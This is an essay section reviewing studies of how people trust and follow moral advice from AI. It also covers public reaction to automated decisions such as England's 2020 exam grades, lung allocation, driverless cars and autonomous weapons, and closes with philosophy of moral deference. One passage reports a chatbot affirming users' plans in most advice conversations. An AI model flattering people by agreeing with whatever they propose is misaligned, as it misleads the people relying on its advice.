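People's dislike of moral advice from machines is clearest when researchers ask about trust. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* summarises four studies by Simon Myers and Jim Everett (2025), with 2,604 participants. Participants trusted human advisers more than machines, even when both gave the same advice.

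Participants also trusted an adviser less, whether human or machine, for giving utilitarian advice. This was true of advice to harm someone for the greater good and of advice to put the welfare of many strangers ahead of people closer to home. Since participants also expected machines to be more utilitarian than people, a machine starts at a disadvantage. People would probably trust the hospital's scoring system less for the same reason, because it openly adds up years of life.

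Whether the expectation is correct depends on the model. The two that Garcia and colleagues tested were no more utilitarian than people, but OpenAI's o1-mini seems to fit the expectation because it often approved of pushing the man off the footbridge.

Participants who agreed with a machine's decision still distrusted it, and expected to disagree with it in future more than they would with a human. Participants in the study by Aharoni and colleagues had preferred GPT-4's passages when they didn't know the source, but at the end of the survey they rated their willingness to ask a chatbot for moral advice at only 2.38 on a scale from 1 to 5.

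Some groups are more open to such advice than others. Zheng and colleagues asked Americans about chatbots' moral authority, mainly to study religion. Participants who prayed and attended services more often also asked chatbots for moral advice more often, with correlations of 0.31 and 0.33 in the two studies. Some religious leaders object to such advice, and Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle.

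Most of the link between religiosity and chatbot use reflected a general habit of seeking advice. More religious people also sought moral advice more often from sources unrelated to religion or AI, and people who did so used chatbots more. A smaller part came from seeing chatbots as trusted moral authorities. Believing that moral questions have objective answers did not help explain the link, which is a little surprising if people consult chatbots to find out what is objectively right.

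These are correlations between questionnaire answers, so they can't show that religion makes people consult chatbots. In the second study, religious people did not see chatbots as significantly more authoritative once the researchers controlled for age, education, income, social status and politics. *God or the machine* (2026), which used samples of 1,021 Chileans and 411 religious Americans, also found that more religious people had more negative attitudes to AI in general. Both findings could be true of the same person, who might worry about what AI will do to society and still ask a chatbot how to treat an estranged son.

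### Does the advice change people's minds?

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) follows up the same researchers' earlier finding that ChatGPT's inconsistent advice swayed people. They showed 1,269 people advice for or against pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, then asked whether pushing him would be right. The advice came with or without an argument, and the researchers attributed it to either ChatGPT or "a moral advisor". The table shows how many people said pushing him was right.

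| Source and form of the advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push |
|---|---|---|
| Moral adviser, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral adviser, without argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |

The direction of the advice made a very large difference, but its source and whether it included an argument had no significant effect. The effect of direction was probably so large partly because few people have a settled view on the footbridge dilemma, no lives depended on their answers, and the question came straight after the advice. The researchers also excluded people who misremembered the advice or its source, and the advice may have influenced those people least.

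Those who followed the advice also rated their adviser's moral authority from 0 to 6. ChatGPT scored 2.79 when its advice came with an argument and 2.29 when it didn't, while the moral adviser scored 3.19 and 2.83. But these participants found the same advice more plausible when it came from ChatGPT. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people welcomed any way out of an unpleasant choice and justified it to themselves afterwards. Hüholt and Szech gave a similar explanation for why people delegated donations to an AI.

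Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, used problems that someone might take to a chatbot. In one, a person has agreed to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then discovers that it would sell for $300 online. In the first study, 189 people in Britain read advice on six such dilemmas. GPT-4o wrote all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that the author was Frederick Shields, a philosophy PhD.

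Participants answered on a scale from −50 (the selfish option) to 50 (the altruistic one). Those who read selfish advice gave answers about 13 points more selfish than those who read altruistic advice. Participants rated Shields as more reliable than the AI, at 57.6 against 51.1 out of 100, and as more trustworthy when the advice was altruistic, but they did not follow his advice significantly more than the AI's.

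The second study gave some of its 490 participants good reason to distrust a chatbot called AdviceAI. Everyone first asked it their own questions, and the researchers had secretly instructed it to be either helpful or useless. The useless version told someone whose teammates weren't doing their share of the work to try daily interpretive dance and potted plants. On a scale from −50 to 50, people rated the useless version's advice at −33 and the helpful version's at 38.

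Both groups then read the same sensible-sounding advice about the laptop or a used car. The advice influenced them about equally, whichever version of AdviceAI they had seen. Answers changed by an average of 18.5 points on the 100-point scale. Selfish advice changed answers more than altruistic advice did (22 points against 15), perhaps because most people started closer to the altruistic end and had more room to move toward the selfish end.

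### Do the machine's reasons matter?

Ignoring an adviser's record would make sense if people were judging the argument for themselves. Landes and colleagues tested this in a third study, in which 663 people read selfish advice with good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones. The good reasons mentioned the fair market price and the uses of an extra $100. The version without reasons gave a recommendation and repeated the facts of the case to fill the space. The absurd version included claims that laptops become sentient and that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

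A recommendation without reasons moved people about 7 points towards selling online, and adding good reasons did not make it significantly more persuasive. Adding absurd reasons moved people about 7 points in the opposite direction, but the researchers had not predicted this result and advise caution about it. They conclude that people defer to a recommendation unless something in it looks obviously wrong.

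Deference is a plausible explanation, but the study doesn't quite establish it. People given a bare recommendation may have supplied the reason themselves, since it's obvious why a seller might prefer $300 to $200, and the filler text reminded them of both prices. Reasons might matter more when they are less obvious, for example to a patient who had never heard how waiting affects survival after a transplant. Still, the result was similar in the footbridge dilemma, where the arguments are quite different, which makes deference more likely.

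Most people said that the advice had not affected their answer, but their own accounts were not much help in showing what influenced them. Those who read good reasons reported rethinking their answer more than those who read none, but their answers did not change significantly more. Hüholt found that nearly everyone asks for an explanation when it is free, but these results suggest that a good explanation may add little to the effect of the verdict itself.

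### Decisions about real money

In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize to give to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another participant, and some decided without a discussion. The study had 572 participants, including the human advisers.

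| | ChatGPT-5.5 | Another participant | No advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | 5.64 | 4.35 | – |
| Adviser's rationality (1 to 7) | 5.82 | 4.45 | – |
| Average donation | £25.80 | £28.30 | £30.40 |

People clearly preferred the machine as an adviser, but the donations did not differ significantly. The evidence that advice had no effect is only weak to moderate, so a small effect is still possible. Increases and decreases can also cancel out in an average, and a few people raised or cut their donation by more than £50 after talking to a human adviser.

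People trusted the machine more here, whereas in the University of Kent studies they trusted the human more, even when both gave the same advice. Differences in the advice may explain much of this contrast. The human advisers here were strangers who wrote 65 words on average, compared with the model's 525. Only 64% of the people they advised believed they were human, although excluding those who doubted it did not change the main results. Participants were also rating a conversation they had just had, rather than their trust in machines in general.

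The model may have had little effect because it mostly agreed with what people already wanted to do. It explicitly or implicitly affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When asked directly how to divide the money, the model gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. But in the conversations where it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, close to the human advisers' £35.90. Participants who felt that their adviser agreed with them also tended to find the adviser less manipulative, so agreeing may improve an adviser's reputation even when it is useless as advice.

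A machine instructed to persuade people can change how much they donate. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), an AI competed with professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm to get people to donate from a £1 bonus. People who talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who talked to a canvasser. A pound is easier to give up than the £97 in Maier and colleagues' study, but the instructions probably mattered too, because Maier and colleagues had told their model only to expect a request for advice.

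Advice from an AI can also make people behave worse. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), people read advice before a die-rolling task that tested their honesty. Advice that promoted dishonesty made them more dishonest, whether a person or an AI had written it.

### Why influence is not authority

Moral advice from machines can influence people who don't see machines as moral authorities, so its influence doesn't contradict what people say in surveys. Shoppers, for example, buy more of the products at eye level without believing that a product's position on the shelf shows whether it is good for them.

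The people who followed ChatGPT's advice about the footbridge rated its moral authority below the middle of the scale, so they did not seem to regard it as much of an epistemic authority. Participants in the third study by Landes and colleagues mostly rejected the idea that AdviceAI's recommendation was in itself a reason to change their answer. Behaviour may be better evidence than what people say, and those who moved after a bare recommendation may have been deferring whether they admitted it or not. But they might want to take the answer back if they found out that the recommendation had moved them. Researchers could usefully test this by telling participants how far the advice had moved them and letting them answer again.

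The fact that people follow a machine's moral advice also can't show that it deserves to be treated as an authority on morality. Most people followed ChatGPT's advice whether it favoured or opposed pushing the man, and the two pieces of advice can't both be right. Whether it is ever reasonable to defer to a machine on a moral question needs a separate argument.

Practical authority is even further from what these experiments measure. It matters when people have heard the machine's view and still disagree, as B does. In an advice experiment, such people give their own answer, and nobody asks whether they have a duty to comply.

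### Why advice reveals little about binding decisions

The seller reads the advice about the laptop. If the seller takes the selfish advice, the uncle loses a bargain, but nobody asked the uncle what he thought of AdviceAI. Most of these experiments study the person making the choice, whereas B, like the uncle, is affected by someone else's choice.

Advice is also easy to refuse. People who read about the fortune-telling squirrels could ignore the recommendation or do the opposite without penalty. A patient who is denied a kidney can't reject the hospital's decision, even if they think its reasons are absurd. People may be relaxed about a chatbot's advice because they can reject it, so they might rate it lower if they had to follow it.

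An adviser can also please everyone by agreeing with each person separately. ChatGPT-5.5 could affirm one participant's plan to give £10 and another's to give £90. A system allocating one kidney cannot agree with both A and B, so it would lose part of what people liked about the adviser.

The research on advice applies to the surgeon who receives the machine's ranking. People found HealthComp more acceptable when it made a recommendation and a doctor made the final decision, presumably because they expected the doctor to exercise independent judgement. If surgeons respond to a bare recommendation as participants did in these experiments, having a doctor make the final decision protects patients less than they think. Surgeons may be harder to sway, because they know far more about transplants than the participants knew about footbridge dilemmas. But their expertise is mostly medical, so it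 doesn't make them harder to sway when the recommendation depends on how much a year of waiting should count.

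## How has the public received automated decisions that carry moral weight?

Governments and companies have already automated some binding decisions, such as exam grades and places on a transplant waiting list. Surveys show what people think of automating such decisions before one affects them. A few well-documented cases show how people reacted afterwards, sometimes very differently.

### Which uses of AI do people find acceptable?

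Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 ways of using or treating AI, from ordering groceries to launching nuclear weapons. The sample matched the US population by sex, age and political affiliation. Each person saw 12 of the 100, chosen at random, and marked whether each was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or a threat to accountability. They then rated how acceptable each was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

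| Use of AI | Average acceptability | Ticked "risky" | Ticked "reduces accountability" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions about launching conventional bombs or missiles | 1.34 | 97% | 64% |
| Criminal sentences, without human review | 1.85 | 91% | 62% |
| Asylum and immigration cases | 2.42 | 77% | 72% |
| Grading student work, without human review | 3.23 | 52% | 67% |
| Driving a car with no human on board | 3.43 | 94% | 38% |
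| Eligibility for government benefits | 3.59 | 49% | 60% |
| Triage in hospital emergency departments | 3.75 | 68% | 46% |

All seven scored below 4, the neutral point. The order partly reflects the wording, because the questions about sentencing and grading ruled out human review, while those about benefits and triage left open whether an official or a nurse would check the result.

The five qualities accounted for 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability when the researchers predicted each item's rating with a formula fitted to the other 99. With only risk and benefit in the formula, the figure fell to 69.6%, so people seem to object to more than bad consequences. Nearly everyone thought both driverless cars and AI-launched missiles were risky, for example, but many more people called the missiles unnatural, and the missiles' acceptability rating was two points lower.

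However, people who already dislike a use of AI may tick every bad quality on the list. To reduce this problem, the researchers gave equal weight to the ticks of people who accepted a use and those of people who rejected it. The qualities then explained 46.6% of the variation, which is still substantial and probably a better guide to how much they matter. Predicting an average is also much easier than predicting one person's opinion. Differences between the items accounted for only 36.7% of the variation in individual ratings, and the rest came from differences between people and from chance.

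### What polls show, and what they can't

Several recent polls asked about particular kinds of decision. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 American adults in July 2026. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on 1,397 adults, and YouGov (2026) polled 1,099. The *National Tracking Poll* (2026), conducted for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked 2,200 adults about weapons. For the UK, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025) reports on a survey of 3,513 people in late 2024.

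| Poll | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov | How much do you trust AI to "make ethical decisions"? | A great deal or a fair amount 23%, not much or not at all 64% |
| Rutgers | What role should AI have in parole, priority for a medical procedure, hiring, loans and college admission? | Final decision without supervision: under 10%. No role at all: 45% to 54% |
| Quinnipiac University | If AI were proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, which would you rely on? | Both 81%, only a human 14%, only AI 3% |
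| Ada Lovelace Institute | Are you concerned about AI assessing eligibility for welfare benefits? | Concerned 59%, up from 44% two years earlier |
| ARI | Should AI weapons ever "decide on their own when to take a human life in war"? | Yes 29%, no 57% |
| Quinnipiac University | Do you support the military using AI to select targets? | Support 36%, oppose 51% |

The Rutgers researchers recruited people through an online panel, so their percentages are less reliable than Quinnipiac's, which come from random phone calls. But the majorities against letting AI decide alone are so large that this doesn't matter much. More people accept AI as an assistant. 34% would let it help with hiring and 26% with parole if it didn't make the final decision.

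Opinion can also shift with the circumstances. In a 2025 Gallup poll, 48% of Americans opposed developing autonomous weapons and 39% supported it, but 53% supported it if other countries developed them first. Opinion also differs between groups. In the UK, 39% of the public but 57% of Black people were concerned about facial recognition in policing. According to NatCen, which runs the British Social Attitudes survey, people with authoritarian views were more positive than people with libertarian views about using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare. Disagreement about automation therefore partly follows older disagreements about values.

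Americans are uneasy about AI in general, and 64% told AP-NORC in October 2026 that it is developing too fast. But a hospital could not use these figures to predict whether its patients would accept a weight of 1 on waiting time. People asked about "AI" don't learn what rule the system would apply, who would decide if the system didn't, or whether they would be in patient A's position or patient B's. Some may oppose AI in medicine while thinking of chatbots and have no objection to a published formula, and others may support it but object strongly to the weight.

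### England's exam grades in 2020

When the British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic, it told England's exams regulator, Ofqual, to award grades anyway and to keep the results close to those of earlier years. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers estimated each student's grade in each subject and ranked the students. A statistical model then used the school's past results in the subject and its current students' earlier attainment to predict how many of each grade those students would have earned. Students received these grades in the order their teachers had ranked them. In subjects where a school had fewer than 15 students, the model relied more on the teachers' estimates.

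Ofqual wanted a grade to mean the same thing in every school and every year. A hospital might make the same argument for its scoring system, and it has some force. Using teachers' estimates alone would have raised the share of A* grades at A level, the exams that decide university places, from 7.7% to 13.9% and rewarded students whose teachers were generous. But under Ofqual's model, a student's grade depended partly on how other students at the same school had done in earlier years. Emails published in Schools Week (John Dickens, 2021) include an objection, written before the results, that this ignored individual merit.

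In the House of Commons Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020), Ofqual's chair, Roger Taylor, gave an example that shows why the objection is hard to answer. Suppose 1,000 students each have an 80% chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 would do badly on the day and get a B. The model had to give about 200 of them a B without an exam, and each of those students could reasonably say they were an A-grade student.

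The A-level results came out on 13 August. The algorithm had downgraded 40% of them, according to HuffPost UK's *Gavin Williamson Overruled Advice Not To Cancel Exams, Says Ofqual Chair*. Three days later, Ofqual decided to abandon the calculated grades. Students eventually received the higher of the teacher's estimate and the calculated grade, according to Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020).

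Critics also said the model was biased against poorer students. The committee's chair cited government figures showing that, at grade C and above, the model had cut teachers' estimates by 10.42% for poorer students and 8.34% for better-off ones. Ofqual replied that the gaps between groups in the final grades were much the same as in other years. Both claims could be true if teachers had been more optimistic about poorer students. Ofqual admitted that private schools gained because they had more small classes, but said teachers' estimates alone would have favoured them even more.

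Ofqual (2020) said in a written statement that the teaching unions had supported the approach and that 89% of respondents to its consultation had agreed with its aims. Taylor concluded that people easily believe a policy is fair overall, but stop believing it when it affects them. He also argued that a better algorithm would not have helped much, because students had no chance to affect their own results. Taylor had an interest in blaming the policy, which ministers chose, rather than the model, which Ofqual designed. But governments also withdrew similar models in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which supports his view.

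### Donor lungs in the United States

The formula that ranks American patients for donor lungs resembles the one that gives patient A 21 points and patient B 16. Until 2023, the rules sorted patients into groups with hard boundaries, such as those inside and outside a circle around the donor's hospital. Since 9 March 2023, a single score has combined all the factors, as the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) describes in *18-month monitoring report available for lung continuous distribution policy*.

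To help set the weights, the OPTN first had researchers analyse how the old rules had ranked patients and estimate the weights those rules implied. It then invited people to compare the factors in pairs, as *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) describes.

| Factor | Weight implied by the old rules | Weight from the 2020 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Distance and ease of delivery | 81% | 10% |
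| Risk of dying on the waiting list | 7% | 18% |
| Survival after transplant | 3% | 19% |
| Age (priority for under-18s in the exercise) | 4% | 22% |
| Being biologically hard to match | 5% | 18% |
| Having donated an organ | – | 11% |

The 81% figure is inflated because it comes from comparing a patient at the donor's hospital with one more than 4,000 nautical miles away. But distance had the largest weight even when the analysts used less extreme distances, so rules that looked logistical had been deciding who got a lung.

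Only 196 people took part in the exercise, and most had a direct connection to transplants. Of these participants, 44% worked in transplant hospitals and 31% were in the patient group, which included family members. They spent an average of eight minutes on it, and Alcorn warned that it was not a public opinion survey. Some groups also disagreed sharply. The old medical score had counted the risk of dying on the list twice as heavily as survival after transplant. Participants from the general public wanted to give 36% of the weight to the risk of dying and 64% to survival, while hospital professionals preferred 56% and 44%. One participant wrote that the sickest should have priority, and another wrote that always treating them first was not the best use of a scarce resource. Time already spent waiting was not one of the factors, so someone who shared B's view could not give it any weight.

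The later proposal gave 25% each to survival on the waiting list and survival after transplant, according to the Organ Donation Alliance's *Changes in Lung Allocation* (2021). The OPTN took public comments on the proposal for two months in 2021, and changed the scoring of blood types six months after the system started. *Lung transplant waitlist deaths drop under new composite allocation system* (Danford, 2025) reports a study of 24,368 patients in which a smaller proportion died or came off the list under the new score. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the policy was meant to have this effect.

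### Self-driving cars

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. If a crash is unavoidable, the rules forbid choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex. They also forbid offsetting one life against another, although programming a car to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under them. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted the ban on weighing lives by personal features. The ban conflicts with the preference of Moral Machine visitors for saving the young.

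Driverless cars already on the road involve less dramatic moral choices, such as how much risk to impose on other people to save a passenger time, and how cautiously to drive where the road layout is confusing. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, was providing more than half a million rides a week in November 2026, according to *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026). Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

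Even so, on 11 November California barred the cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued rides in cities. The car news site Carscoops reported that by the end of the month Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one without a fix.

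California objected to how the cars behaved at a road closure, not to whom they would sacrifice in a dilemma. The rides show that many passengers accept the cars, in the sense of using them. Pedestrians and other drivers are also affected by the cars' decisions, but ride numbers can't show whether they accept the cars.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons raise the questions of whether a machine may decide to kill at all and how it should tell fighters from civilians. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) criticises a Defense Department memo that apparently dropped a requirement about human judgement. It also describes Anthropic's refusal to let the Pentagon use its products for weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement.

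Governments discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva in November 2026. The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The talks run by consensus, so any country can block an agreement. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to making it binding.

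A government's position in Geneva is poor evidence of what its citizens accept. In the ARI poll, 72% of Americans supported requiring a human operator to approve lethal force, while their government opposed binding rules. American polls also don't reach the people American weapons are most likely to kill.

### Did good outcomes win people over?

The lung formula and driverless taxis may have survived partly because both seem to have reduced deaths or injuries. Ofqual's model also performed reasonably well by its own standard. In Ofqual's tests on 2019 data, the approach predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects, but a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

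Students may also have rejected the model because of how it affected their own grades. The replacement grades were never lower and often higher, so students could have welcomed the change without preferring teachers' judgement to statistics. The change burdened universities and the next year's students, who had to compete for the same places. If outcomes explain the reaction, the people who complained were responding to their own outcomes rather than those of the whole population.

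Surveys also suggest that people want more than good results. Eriksson and colleagues found that perceived benefit did not significantly predict the acceptability of organizations' uses of AI after accounting for the other four qualities, whereas reduced accountability did. In the Quinnipiac poll, most people still wanted a human involved in reading scans even if AI was more accurate, though some may have thought the two together would do better than either alone.

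### Could people see and contest the procedure?

In the UK survey, 65% said that a way to appeal against AI decisions would make them more comfortable with AI, and 61% said the same about information on how AI had reached its decisions. The lung formula fits this explanation, because the OPTN published the proposed weights and asked for comments before adopting them. But Ofqual had also consulted the public and planned an appeals process, so a visible procedure with appeals can't be enough to secure public acceptance.

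Acceptance may depend more on what people can contest. A lung patient's score depends largely on the patient's own condition, which doctors can reassess with new tests. Students in 2020 could not change their school's past results, and the autumn exams came too late for many university places. The cases differ in too many other ways to settle the point, so the experiments on fair procedures in a later section are a better test.

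European law gives people some power to contest automated decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. If such a decision rests on a contract or on consent, the person can demand human intervention and challenge the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires that people overseeing high-risk systems, including many used in education, welfare and emergency triage, be able to override them and be aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest. The Act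 does not cover military systems. These protections would not change the rule itself, and a human reviewer could correctly apply a weight of 1 and still refuse B the kidney.

### Did people notice the moral choice?

Only 18% of people in the UK survey had heard of AI assessing eligibility for welfare benefits, yet 59% were concerned about it when asked. So at least four in ten were concerned about a use of AI they had not heard of. Before the survey they would have had no reason to complain, and an official could have mistaken their silence for acceptance.

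The old lung rules may have lasted partly for the same reason. They gave distance a large weight but did not state it as a percentage, so estimating it took a statistical analysis. People noticed the effects of Ofqual's model because students across England received their grades on the same morning, and many knew that their teachers had expected better. Campaigners and governments have noticed the moral choice in autonomous weapons, but much of the public may not have. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, found that 56% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

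People who notice a moral choice don't always reject the system that makes it. Those who commented on the lung exercise generally supported the project, even though they had to put numbers on whose life should come first. But they commented before anyone had missed out on a transplant because of the new score, and most were connected enough to transplants to know about the exercise.

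## Is it reasonable to defer to a machine on a moral question?

People can tolerate a lung formula or a driverless taxi without believing that it gets the moral question right. Suppose a hospital committee has to review w, the weight on waiting time, and one member, Ruth, has no settled view. She asks a machine what w should be, and it answers 1. Experiments suggest that a recommendation like this, given without reasons, may well influence her, but that doesn't settle whether it should.

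If Ruth comes to believe that w should be 1 because the machine gave that answer, without understanding why, that is moral deference. *A plea for moral deference* defends the practice but notes that philosophers have called it "unacceptable", "off-putting" and "fishy". In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, Howell (2012) imagined an app that answers moral questions as easily as a map app gives directions. He thinks relying on the moral app is problematic in a way that relying on the map app isn't, even if there are objective moral truths and the moral app is known to be reliable.

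Whether it is reasonable for Ruth to defer depends largely on what she takes on trust. She might accept the machine's answer because it has more information than she does about how long waits damage health. Howell calls this empirical deference, and hardly anyone objects to it. She might already care about both years of life and fairness to the queue, and ask the machine which weighting best fits her values. This is derivative deference, in which the machine works out what her own values imply. Or she might have no view on whether waiting matters at all and adopt the machine's answer to that too. Howell calls this foundational deference and finds it the most troubling. Ruth is no longer deferring if she hears the machine's reason, finds it convincing and would keep her view even after learning that the machine was faulty.

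### What deference leaves out

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Alison Hills argued that adults who can think about moral questions have strong reasons to do so for themselves. One of her examples is Eleanor, who enjoys meat, realises that eating it raises moral issues, and simply accepts a reliable friend's word that it is wrong. Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. For Hills, understanding means being able to follow an explanation, give one in your own words, and reach the right conclusion in a similar case.

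Ruth would soon notice that she doesn't know why waiting counts. Suppose a doctor forgot for two years to put a patient on the waiting list. If waiting counts because people suffer while they wait, those two years should count. If it counts because people should take their turn in a queue, perhaps those years shouldn't. Ruth can't tell whether to count them if she knows only that w is 1.

*Moral Testimony* (Hills, 2013) also considers whether trusting others on moral matters damages a person's character. Howell focuses on character because he doubts that understanding is all that matters. He imagines Urkel, who can apply and explain any moral theory but has no moral intuitions, so he asks the app for his basic premises. Ursula can't explain her moral views well, but she reliably does the right thing and has the right feelings about it. Urkel does better on Hills's test, yet Ursula seems the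 better person. Howell concludes that deference bypasses character. A generous person notices who needs help and is glad to give it. Someone who gives because an app said so is sincerely trying to do right, but the belief doesn't come from generosity and may not fit with what they feel.

*In defense of moral testimony* (Sliwa, 2012) replies that people take moral advice all the time and are often right to. In one example, a couple wonder whether it would be fair to ask the richer set of parents to pay more towards their wedding, and they ask a friend whose judgement they trust. They have good reason to, because they would benefit from one of the answers, which could bias their own judgement. The friend may also be better at judging what is fair, a skill that Sliwa compares to reading X-rays because both improve with practice.

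Hills would let the couple use the friend's opinion to guide their own reflection, but not simply believe it. Sliwa answers that more reflection may only let self-interest bias their judgment again. She also argues that the problem in the disturbing cases is the person's need to ask. If Sam sees a child drowning and phones a friend to ask whether saving her is worth ruining his suit, it is troubling that he needs to ask, but given that he does, phoning is the best thing he can do.

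Howell and Sliwa disagree less than they seem to. Howell accepts that people should often defer, but thinks only that it would have been better to reach the same knowledge without deferring. *Testimony and moral understanding* (2013), a short reply to Hills, likewise argues that relying on testimony can be less than ideal without being bad.

David Enoch added an argument from risk in *A Defense of Moral Deference* (2014). Suppose Ruth would pick the right patient in 60% of hard cases and the machine would in 80%. If she uses her own judgement, she wrongs someone in 40% of those cases instead of 20%. This seems to me to settle the matter when the decision affects other people. B has much more reason to care whether Ruth's belief is true than whether it expresses her character. B also has some interest in Ruth's understanding, because the committee will have to explain its weight to the patients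 who lose out because of it. But this argument assumes that the machine is right in 80% of hard cases, and nobody has told Ruth how to check that.

### Are there any moral experts?

A. J. Ayer thought it presumptuous of philosophers to pose as champions of virtue. Peter Singer disagreed in *Moral Experts* (1972), arguing that people are better placed to reach sound moral conclusions if they reason well, know moral theories and concepts, and have time to gather facts and think, as moral philosophers often do.

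A language model fits parts of the description of a moral expert better than any philosopher, since it has been trained on more writing about ethics than anyone could read. Rodríguez-López and Rueda (2023), in *Artificial moral experts*, conclude that some AI systems could qualify. They answer the usual objections to moral expertise. Even if morality has no objective truths, there can still be better and worse judges of it, as there are of films. If experts disagree, people can consult several, as patients do with doctors. Although everyone makes moral judgements, some people make them better than others. Deferring to an expert is also compatible with autonomy, because choosing an adviser is itself an autonomous act.

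These replies show only that moral experts are possible, and Ruth needs more than that. The philosopher Sarah McGrath said in *Are there moral experts?*, an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, that any student who had paid attention in an introductory course would nearly meet Singer's criteria. She added that when the professors who best meet them contradict one another, some of them must be wrong. Rodríguez-López and Rueda themselves quote Julia Driver's distinction between someone who is expert at analysing moral questions and someone who more often reaches true moral judgements. Singer's criteria describe the first kind of expert, so a machine could meet them by setting out every argument about w superbly and still be no likelier than Ruth to choose correctly.

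McGrath's working hypothesis in her book *Moral Knowledge*, as Phillips (2020) reports in a review, is that people can acquire moral knowledge in any of the ways they acquire ordinary empirical knowledge, which would include taking someone's word. In *Skepticism about Moral Expertise as a Puzzle for Moral Realism* (2011), she asks why moral deference should then seem odd when deferring to a physicist does not. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* suggests that moral deference looks like deferring to an equal, which is odd in any subject. If so, it would not be odd to defer to a machine known to be better at moral judgment, but it is difficult to know that a machine is better.

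### The identification problem

McGrath compares moral advisers with weather apps. If an app forecasts rain in the next half hour, its user can check by going outside, without understanding meteorology or consulting a rival app. Similarly, people who are bad at judging shoes or directions can still tell whether the shoes pinch or the driver got lost. But when Peter Singer, a utilitarian, and Christine Korsgaard, a Kantian, reach different verdicts, someone trying to find out which of them is more reliable would need a list of right answers, and can only draw one up by making moral judgements. A person with good judgement has less need of an adviser, and a person with poor judgement will choose a poor adviser who agrees with them.

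Owen and Nadia are also on the committee. Owen thinks w should be 1, and Nadia thinks it should be 3. They test two machines on the same four pairs of patients. In each pair, the younger patient would gain more years and the older has waited longer.

| Younger patient's extra years of life | Older patient's extra years of waiting | Machine using a weight of 1 | Machine using a weight of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
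| 20 | 2 | Younger | Younger |
| 3 | 5 | Older | Older |
| 10 | 5 | Younger | Older |
| 8 | 4 | Younger | Older |

Owen gives the weight-1 machine four out of four and the weight-3 machine two. Nadia gives the reverse. Both marked honestly, and each has certified the machine that decides as they would. The philosopher Michael Cholbi makes a related, more general point that the conditions a moral expert must satisfy depend on moral theory.

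They might both accept a test based on each machine's record in cases where everyone agrees. Both machines pass this test because they agree on the first two pairs, and a thousand more pairs like those would not distinguish them. The record is still useful because it would expose a machine that chose between patients by the alphabetical order of their surnames. Howell suggests that someone could check an adviser within the range of values they judge well and then trust it outside that range. That is reasonable when the new cases require the same skill, but correct answers in cases where one consideration plainly outweighs another are poor evidence that an adviser can weigh considerations that are close.

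Sound factual reasoning and coherence don't distinguish the two machines either, because both can predict survival equally well and each applies its own formula consistently.

Endorsement after reflection is more promising, because it can count in favour of an adviser who disagrees with you. In McGrath's version, if I have usually come to agree with you after we disagreed, I have some reason to think you are right where we disagree now. If Nadia has disagreed with a machine about 20 other moral questions and, after months of thought, has come to agree with it on 15, she ought to be less sure of her 3.

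How much less depends on why she changed her mind. ChatGPT's advice swayed people in both directions on the footbridge dilemma, so a persuasive machine could get people to endorse almost anything. Nadia's changes of mind are better evidence if they last and if she sticks with them after hearing the best case for her old view. Researchers could check this by having the same model argue for opposite conclusions to different groups. If each group accepted whatever conclusion it heard, their endorsement would be very weak evidence.

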